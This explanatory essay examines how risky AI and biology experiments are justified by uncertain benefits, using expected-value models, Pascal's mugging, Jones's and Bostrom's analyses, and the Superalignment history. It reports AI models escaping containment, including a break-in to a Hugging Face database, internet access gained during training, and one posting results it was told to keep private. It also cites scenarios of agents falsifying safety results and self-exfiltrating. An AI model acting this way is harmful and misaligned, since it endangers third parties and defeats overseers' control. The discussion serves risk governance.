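# How risky experiments are justified by uncertain hopes of success in AI and related research

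## What makes an experiment risky and a benefit speculative

A high-risk experiment is research that could seriously harm people outside the team that runs it. Examples include making a pathogen spread more easily and training an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can break into other people's computers. Researchers often defend such work by citing a large benefit that might follow, such as a vaccine, a discovery or a defence against somebody else's weapon. The benefit is uncertain, and sometimes nobody has tried to estimate how likely it is. Researchers in nuclear physics, particle physics and medicine have long dealt with this problem, and AI developers now face it too.

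In July 2026, OpenAI removed the usual safeguards from two of its models to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and content. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were not on board.

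### Risk of failure and risk of harm

When research funders call a project "high-risk", they usually mean that it may not work, rather than that it could cause harm. According to the National Academies' *Investing in High-Risk and Breakthrough Research*, a task group of the US National Science Board noted in 2004 that "high-risk" research had no formal definition, so nobody could work out how much of it the National Science Foundation was funding. A later OECD working paper, *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research*, picks out three features of such work, none of which is danger to bystanders: it is more basic, more general and more novel than ordinary research. The paper links these features to long time horizons and high uncertainty.

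Funders have good reasons to want more high-risk research. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Kornberg's complaint that funders turn down work that isn't "virtually certain of success", although groundbreaking work lies at the other extreme. The OECD's *Effective policies to foster high-risk/high-reward research* describes a worry that countries that neglect unconventional ideas will compete less well and solve fewer of their problems. Some funders have acted on these concerns. In the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, applicants stay anonymous and the fund's scientific board first checks whether a proposal is plausible and unusual enough to qualify. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre asks what happens when a funder treats failure "not as a flaw, but as part of the model".

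That attitude makes sense for a grant programme. If a project fails, the funder loses the grant money and the researcher loses some years of time, but both accepted that risk in advance.

People who worry about laboratory accidents use "risky" to mean dangerous to the public. Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research* describes mishandled samples of anthrax, bird flu, smallpox and Ebola at US government laboratories, and the fear that a pathogen could escape and start an outbreak. Megan Palmer, a security scholar at Stanford, said in the article that the country lacked adequate processes and enough public information to judge the size of the benefits and risks of such work. This kind of risk doesn't depend on whether an experiment is likely to yield good science, since even a routine experiment that is almost sure to work can be dangerous.

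"Risk" can mean the chance that a project fails or the chance that it hurts other people, and an argument can confuse the two. Someone might argue that great discoveries require risk and timid committees hold science back, so anyone who objects to a risky experiment is being timid. This uses a point about grants that may come to nothing to defend an experiment that may hurt strangers. The case for bold funding was persuasive because the loss was limited and fell on people who had chosen to risk it. The harm from a dangerous experiment may have no such limit, and Hugging Face had not chosen to take the risk.

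Part of the funders' case also applies to dangerous fields, where too much caution can prevent useful treatments from being developed. But a high chance of failure, which a bold funder can accept in a harmless project, counts against a dangerous one. A funder may be satisfied if nine harmless projects fail and the tenth succeeds, but nine failed dangerous projects would expose people nearby to danger nine times without benefiting them. Some experiments are also most dangerous when they succeed. For example, a model that learns to find flaws in software becomes a hazard because the training worked.

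### The parts of a speculative success claim

A speculative success claim is a claim that work may bring a large benefit, where the chance of that benefit is small or nobody has measured it. The claim needs four parts before anyone can check it:

1. *A promised benefit.* What good would come about, and for whom?
2. *A chance.* How likely is the benefit, and what is that estimate based on?
3. *A route.* Which steps lead from this particular experiment to the benefit, and who has to carry them out?
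4. *A comparison.* How much of the benefit could people get by a safer route, or by waiting? Whatever the experiment adds beyond that is its counterfactual benefit.

Benefits are easy to promise. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names gains in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life, but gives no probability for them in that passage. He does loosely compare AI with other ways to speed up the search for treatments. He trained as a biologist and says he moved to AI in 2014 after concluding that it would eventually be the most effective way to do so.

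Amodei also objects that people usually imagine AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, when the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. He is right that the odds can change, but the benefits depend on choices too, so anyone who promises them should say which choices they are assuming. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. Amodei does attach a condition. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he says that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it came to think otherwise. That condition rests on the company's own belief, which outsiders cannot directly measure.

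OpenAI makes a more solid case in *People must remain in control of the future*, where its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, and that it is therefore imperative to keep building smarter AI. Benefits that have already arrived are evidence that a better model would bring more. But they don't show how much the next training run would add, because people could keep using the models they have. The case still lacks a comparison between what the new model would do for patients and what the current one would do, or what the same new model would do a year later with better safeguards.

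Claims about a single experiment are easier to check than claims about a whole field. The July test, for example, promised knowledge of what the models could do. This benefit was hardly speculative, because the chance of learning something was high and few steps separated the test from that knowledge. The weak part of the justification was the comparison with a safer version of the same test. OpenAI has since put stricter isolation around this kind of work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports great cost and delay to the company's research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. A safer version can be worth choosing despite such burdens, but someone has to make the comparison before the experiment starts.

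### Where harm can arise in AI work

AI developers now think a model can be dangerous before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Research covers two distinct activities, training and testing.

Developers first train a model to predict text, a phase they call pretraining. Later they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which software rewards the model for the results of its actions. During RL the model may write and run programs or use other tools on real computers, and if those computers are not fully isolated, it can act outside them. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the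 internet. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any RL run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

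**Tests of dangerous abilities.** To find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon, developers test it on tasks of that kind. They often use a version without the public product's guardrails, because a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. The most dangerous version of the model is therefore running during the test, and the safety of outsiders depends on how well it is contained. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' written policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found plans to run such tests during training as well as before and after release.

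**Use inside the company.** Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first, and some never to be released. Staff give these models real work and access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that once AI agents do much of a company's research, an agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment, plant errors in code, or use the company's computers for unauthorised research. Thieves could steal the model, or it could copy itself outside the company. Clymer and colleagues call some of their scenarios for rapid self-improvement speculative, so reviewers should ask of the hazards,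 as of the benefits, how likely they are and how they would come about. Simpler misbehaviour has already happened. An unreleased OpenAI model had instructions to keep its test results private, but according to Transformer it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them.

Once a model is released, some customers may misuse it, and the developer can no longer foresee every use. Developers can limit this by releasing the model in steps or restricting who gets access, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the possible release strategies. Decisions about release cannot undo harm that happened at earlier stages.

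OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that as models become more capable, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also ...". This statement carries some weight because it came just after a real break-in and from a company with a commercial reason to play the point down. One reason the risks grow is that a model that is good at finding security flaws can escape from a container that held its weaker predecessor. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployment and the largest RL runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

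OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company requires itself to use stronger safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs them before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if no one plans to release it.

### Dual use, and who decides

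Dual-use research produces results that can be used to protect or to harm. Biologists met this problem early, since knowing how a pathogen spreads may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. In 2008 the OECD described a "dual use dilemma" in the life sciences, in which the open exchange of materials and knowledge that drives progress also makes deliberate misuse easier and cheaper. In AI the plainest example is computer security. CyberInsider noted in August 2026 that a model that finds weaknesses in software and writes programs to exploit them is useful to both defenders and attackers. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI says it will ask an outside council to advise on the boundary between useful ability and misuse, and adds that any frontier model in the industry may be open to such misuse.

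Dual use makes a speculative claim of success harder to judge because the same result could produce both the promised benefit and the feared harm. An experiment that is more likely to succeed can also be more likely to cause harm. The outcome then depends largely on who gets the result first and how fast defenders can act on it.

The gains and harms also tend to reach different people. If the hopes come true, patients and the wider public may eventually gain a great deal. The developer gains revenue, reputation and a lead over rivals sooner. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 brought in $81 billion, according to WPXI. The harm can fall on a company like Hugging Face, or on a population that has never heard of the experiment.

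Those people rarely have a say in these decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders may not even know that there is a decision to make. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public see too little of developers' internal use of their models to measure or govern its risks. California's law requires large developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk from internal use, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that such laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices themselves.

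Developers currently decide whether to proceed with risky AI research, but OpenAI itself has argued that more people should have a say. The company wrote that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without human help must depend on "informed democratic choices" about benefits and risks, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It later said that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The Greek outlet InfoCom observed in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

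### From proposal to experiment

A dangerous proposal becomes an experiment in several steps, though real projects often skip or reorder some of them. The people behind it weigh the hoped-for success against the possible harm. To do that honestly, they need to estimate the chances of both success and disaster, which require different kinds of evidence. If the balance looks doubtful, someone is likely to argue that a competitor will do the work anyway. Researchers who create a hazard to study it, whether a more dangerous pathogen or a deliberately dangerous AI system, also argue that the knowledge will protect people. A committee or a company's own safety group then reviews the plan. Once the work begins, someone must have the power to stop it and must decide when it may resume. Throughout, the field's habits shape what everyone involved considers an acceptable risk, and those habits can change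 without a deliberate decision.

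## Weighing a small chance of success against a risk of harm

The usual way to weigh an uncertain benefit against an uncertain harm is to compare their expected values. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives is worth five lives. For a high-risk experiment, the rule is to proceed only if

p × B > q × H + C

where p is the chance of success, B is the size of the benefit, q is the chance of disaster, H is the size of the harm and C is the ordinary cost in money and time. Everything has to be in the same units, so someone must decide, for example, how much money counts as much as a life.

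An experiment might have a 0.1% chance of leading to a treatment that saves 1,000,000 lives, and a 0.01% chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000,000 people. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 lives saved. The expected harm is 0.0001 × 10,000,000, or 1,000 deaths. These are equal, so any other drawback would make the experiment's expected harm greater than its expected benefit.

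But the researchers could easily be wrong about their chance of success by a factor of ten in either direction. They may also have a safer method, such as working with a harmless organism. If the safer method would save 90% as many lives on average, only the remaining 10% counts as a benefit of choosing the dangerous experiment.

| Chance of success | Expected lives saved | Expected lives saved beyond the safer method | Expected deaths |
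|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Without the safer method, the experiment looks excellent at the top of the table and terrible at the bottom. With it, even the optimistic estimate only breaks even. The result depends on the chance of success, the chance of disaster and how well the safer method works, and in many real cases nobody has measured any of them. Guesses about success often come from the people who want to do the work, and calculations of the danger can be wrong. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows what a supporter of the experiment has to believe, which in this example is that the chance of success is above 1%.

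### Tiny chances of vast benefits

A common objection to the rule is that it can justify almost anything if the promised benefit is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts it, but the mugger points out that Pascal is committed to maximising expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make up for it. In Russell's (2022) sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal explains that he gave up the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

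A research director could similarly argue that even a one-in-a-billion chance of ending all disease justifies a good deal of danger.

One reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows, a larger promise is worth no more than a smaller one. In Russell's sequel, a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities. Every alternative also has some tiny chance of a vast reward. The money for a dangerous experiment might lead to the same cure if spent on safer research.

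These replies don't show that people should ignore all small probabilities. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic, based on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares some causes that are unlikely to succeed with voting in an election, which few people regard as a mugging. The chance that one vote decides an election is tiny, but past elections and polls give some basis for estimating it, while nothing comparable supports the mugger's promise. A speculative claim that an experiment will succeed may be closer to either case.

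The same problem arises with speculative disasters. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10^16 people who might live in future, by one of Bostrom's more conservative estimates, would raise the figure to 10 billion. Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because the figure comes from multiplying a very small number by a very large one. He prefers to leave future generations out of the argument, since the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act.

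### Harm that nobody can undo

The average outcome is a good guide for someone who makes many small bets and can recover from a loss, but it is a worse guide when a single loss would be unrecoverable. William Saunders, who worked for three years at OpenAI on making advanced AI safe, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, and that this is the right attitude when a failure would be unrecoverable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a person can.) A team that delays an experiment can usually run it later, when it knows more, but a team can't undo a pandemic it has caused.

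Supporters of the expected-value rule can answer that the rule already allows for this. They can count missing out on what people would learn by waiting as a disadvantage of going ahead now, and assign a very large value to H. That works in principle, but a quick comparison of lives saved with lives lost leaves both out.

Any limit on acceptable risk has to cover a whole programme of experiments, including those of other developers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying that number to each new model. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it may presumably do so again with the next, and so may its competitors. After 35 independent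 releases at 2% each, humanity would have less than an even chance of having survived.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

Häggström asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with two family members when a bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whom he thinks OpenAI's models may endanger.

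The expected-value rule takes no account of who gains and who loses, so a thousand patients saved and a thousand bystanders killed add up to zero. Doctors deal with this by asking each patient for informed consent, which the patient can refuse. Häggström admits that this doesn't carry over easily to a technology that affects everyone. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that no large project can go ahead if everyone has a veto, but that it is wrong to call it informed consent if people can't opt out.

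Häggström's answer is collective consent, given through democratic elections in which voters understand the risks. His later essay *Full speed ahead!* suggests getting the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. No institution exists to hold such a vote. Saunders makes the more practical request that developers seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get in the circumstances. At a minimum, people with no conflict of interest should take part in the decision. Their involvement would not settle the values of p and q, but it would mean that the people who stand to gain no longer choose both numbers by themselves.

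### The cost of refusing

Refusing to run an experiment can also lead to deaths: if it would bring a cure forward by a year, everyone the cure would have saved that year dies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this argument to AI. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

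This is a fair objection to anyone who treats doing nothing as safe. But only the deaths that the experiment would prevent count against refusing it, and if it is merely delayed, only those that occur during the delay count. A company that postpones a training run for six months to improve its safeguards isn't responsible for everyone who dies in those six months. Working out how many of those deaths count requires knowing the chance of success and the counterfactual benefit, neither of which has been measured.

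### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examines how much danger would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI as a whole. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but carries a fixed chance of human extinction each year it is used. He then asks how many years society should run it to get the highest expected welfare.

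He needs to express lives and income in the same units. The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, one more year of AI has an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never start.

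As consumption grows while the AI runs, each life becomes worth more compared with extra income. At a 1% annual risk, society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on people's risk aversion, which Jones represents with γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster extra income loses its value as people get richer.

With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with an extinction risk of about 2%.

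Jones says that the 1% and 2% annual risks are "completely made up". When γ is 1, replacing 1% with 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. This more sophisticated model therefore has the same weakness as the worked example.

Jones's other model has a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. It also allows for AI halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

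| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. But longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live, and extra years don't lose value the way a second car does. If AI cures diseases, the acceptable risk rises to more than one in four.

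Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also makes lives longer, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would also live longer.

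The model leaves out some things that would favour caution. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the danger. He cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delay can be best when a technology's harms are partly irreversible. Because each person's own risk is the same, his model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view many people would reject.

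Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include the option of pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results on pausing, and that with the error corrected, pausing was the best choice in some cases. The error shows that the calculation can go wrong even when everyone accepts the assumptions.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

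Bostrom's 2026 paper asks when superintelligence would be best for people who are alive today. He sets aside future generations, whom he says he may consider in later work. In his simplest model, an average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

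(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom assumes here that superintelligence will stop ageing if it doesn't kill everyone, but that is also speculative. If people who survive the launch have only a 10% chance of getting the 1,400-year lifespan and otherwise live for 40 years as before, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 77%. It drops to about 25% if the chance is 1%, and to about 3% if the chance is 0.1%. Nobody has measured this probability either. In the PDF of the paper, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version posted online as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a better word, "plausible".

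Bostrom's later models let society wait while researchers make AI safer. Another year's delay is worthwhile roughly as long as it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die in that year. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the initial risk is 20% and 9.4 years when it is 50%. If safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk. These figures are based on valuing a year of life in the distant future the same as a year now. Discounting future years by 3% a year extends the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. With that discounting, society should never launch at a 50% risk if safety isn't improving.

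One of Bostrom's assumptions makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To get an average of 40 more years of life, he gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of 8 billion people. Most people face a low risk now and a much higher one in old age. Even at a death rate of 1%, which allows for some aging, Bostrom's equations give a wait of more than eight years instead of eight months.

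Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest after AGI exists but before its developers put it to wide use, because researchers can then test the real system. He concludes that a pause of some months or a few years at that point is often best, and sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his view, safety tests help only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans because of the results. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret programmes or less careful countries, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

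In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that this disclaimer is not enough, because Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first and policymakers may take it literally. He also objects that Bostrom counts years and quality of life but leaves out most of what people want. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also finds no discussion of consent in the paper.

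In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper replied that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that each part is worth studying separately. This reasonably justifies the research, but only weakly justifies basing decisions on its results, because the other parts might give a different answer. Another comment noted that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

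The person who decides may not weigh the risks as the public would. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. Bostrom likewise notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. These groups could want different things even if they agreed about every probability.

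### How strong the evidence should be

Jones and Bostrom calculate how much risk would be acceptable under their assumptions, while Häggström and Saunders ask what a developer should have to show before taking the risk. Häggström won't name his own Faust parameter, but he believes the current risk from AI is in the double-digit percentages, well above it. He accepts that others may dispute this estimate, but his main point is that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks they have failed to do this.

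Saunders would require "overwhelming evidence of net benefit" before anyone imposes a significant risk on others. He says developers should examine the benefits as rigorously as the harms, include harms to the rest of society, and have independent people check their assessment for bias. They should also leave a wide margin for error. Benefits worth 1.1 times the harms aren't enough, he says, but ten times might be, if the developers are confident that they haven't made a tenfold mistake.

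The experiment at the start of this section had an expected benefit of 1,000 lives and an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, so it would fail this test. With a 1% chance of success, it would just reach the tenfold margin, but it would pass only if no safer method existed and the team could rule out a tenfold error, such as an estimate of success that was ten times too high.

Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. He puts a mathematical proof first, though he thinks it is impossible for AI, followed by a well-understood theory that gives precise risks. A safety case that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing, ranks below these, followed by extensive tests that try and fail to find dangerous abilities. Arguments that no independent person has examined rank near the bottom, and a general feeling that the system is probably fine ranks last. Where a catastrophe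 is possible, he considers it unacceptable to patch one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because nobody would know how many similar problems remained.

Ideally, Saunders would want proof that the risk is acceptably low, no matter how large the benefits are. He fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to provide that proof, so he settles for weighing benefits against risks, with the margin as protection.

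A tenfold margin could stop careful developers from doing almost anything while less careful ones carry on, and competitors are quick to make this argument. One alternative is to require high confidence that an experiment does more good than harm, such as a 95% chance after allowing for the team's own bias. This would allow some experiments with a modest but well-established benefit, while still blocking one justified by a huge reward and a guess about the odds.

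## How the chance of success is estimated

The first estimate of an experiment's chance of success usually comes from the people who propose it. They know the method best, but they are also competing with other teams for funding. A team that admits to a 5% chance may lose to one that calls its work promising, even if the second team's project is no better.

Even honest estimates can mislead a funder who uses them to choose projects. Suppose 100 projects each have a 5% chance of success, but half the teams estimate 2.5% and the other half estimate 10%. A funder who backs the most hopeful proposals will choose only teams that estimated 10%, and will expect 10% of the projects to succeed when only about 5% will.

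Sociologists study such promises in a field called the sociology of expectations. They start from the observation that a promise attracts money, staff and rivals long before anyone knows whether it is true. Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into an obligation, because once enough people believe that something can be done, researchers have to pursue it or appear to fall behind. The extra money may also raise the real chance of success, so a confident forecast can help make itself true.

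Donald MacKenzie, who studied the development of nuclear missile guidance, argued that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than managers and users one step away. He called this the "certainty trough". It is a problem for risky research because the people who approve an experiment are often one step away from it.

Vague promises are the hardest to correct because no result can prove them wrong. This is true of a claim that a model will help cure disease, or that a more dangerous virus will help vaccine designers, if it doesn't specify a disease or a date.

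### Surveys and famous successes

Asking many experts can cancel out individual mistakes, but not a bias they share. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. They know the model well, but they work for the company that sells it, which may bias them all toward optimism.

The 58% is the share of employees who expected a discovery, not the chance of one. If every employee thought the chance was 51%, all of them might say they expected it. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction. He thinks over 95% of the staff should have expected the discovery, although the chance of it happening may be lower than that.

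Another common method is to cite past breakthroughs that began as speculative research. In the 1970s Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced medical advances to the research behind them, and judged that 40% of the essential articles had no clinical aim when the work was done. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* describes later attempts to check this result. One count with a revised method put the share of basic research at 2% to 21%, and Grant and colleagues called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid".

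Even a reliable version of that study couldn't show the chance of success. Comroe and Dripps started with successes and looked backwards, so they could learn how many successes depended on basic research, but not how many basic research projects led to a success. Learning that requires starting with the promises and following all of them forwards.

### What became of 101 promising discoveries

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) did this for medicine in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They found 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked how far each idea had got by October 2002, including whether it had reached a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the new treatment.

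| Stage | Number | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in a leading journal | 101 | 100% | – |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| In wide use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

No single stage looks hopeless, but together they leave one success in 101. A proposer who judges each stage separately can easily miss this.

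Most of the ideas dropped out before any randomised trial. Ideas that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. Ideas from papers with an industry author moved to human studies about eight times as fast, though companies may have joined the projects that already looked best.

Better selection might improve these odds, but people don't always use the evidence they have when choosing what to test. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments later tested in humans had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as the others had.

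The 2003 figures are a useful warning, but not a probability that applies directly to AI. They concern medical ideas from around 1980, which had to pass through slow human trials, whereas a developer can put a better model into use within weeks. The study counted successes without measuring their value, and one very good drug could justify 100 failures. It also couldn't include uses that began after 2002. AI might change the success rate by choosing better candidates or designing better trials.

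The sample is also small. With one success in 101, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The imaginary experiment in the previous section needed a chance of success above 1% to be worth its danger, and we can't tell from this record whether a similar project would have one.

### The promise of Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting it to do what people intend. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to run it and align ever more capable systems. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement.

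This promise was better than most because it had a deadline, a budget and a test of success, which was whether the team's evidence convinced other experts in machine learning and safety. But Sutskever and Leike gave no probability of success. They wrote that they were optimistic but "not guaranteed to succeed", which could mean a 90% chance or a 10% one.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, when both its leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had defined the promise clearly. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were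 anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

This history is weak evidence about whether the team could have succeeded with four years and its full budget, but it shows that an estimate should include the chance that the organisation withdraws its support. If a safety project has a 30% chance of success with full funding and none without it, and the chance of full funding is 50%, its overall chance is 15%. Meanwhile, the company may carry on with the dangerous work that the safety project was meant to make acceptable.

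OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research continued after the team ended. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could also work on alignment. According to Fortune (2026), the system could set its own research questions. The Information reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced system by March 2028.

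OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. An intern, as OpenAI uses the term, is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting a target on time is some evidence that the next one is realistic. But OpenAI judged its own success, and its agents still needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was also a tiny part of the agents' output, and a system that sets its own questions would have to be good at it.

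OpenAI says it doesn't know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI that stays aligned, and that it can't assume safety work will keep up. It gives a date for an automated researcher but not for any alignment result.

### Anthropic's test of automated alignment research

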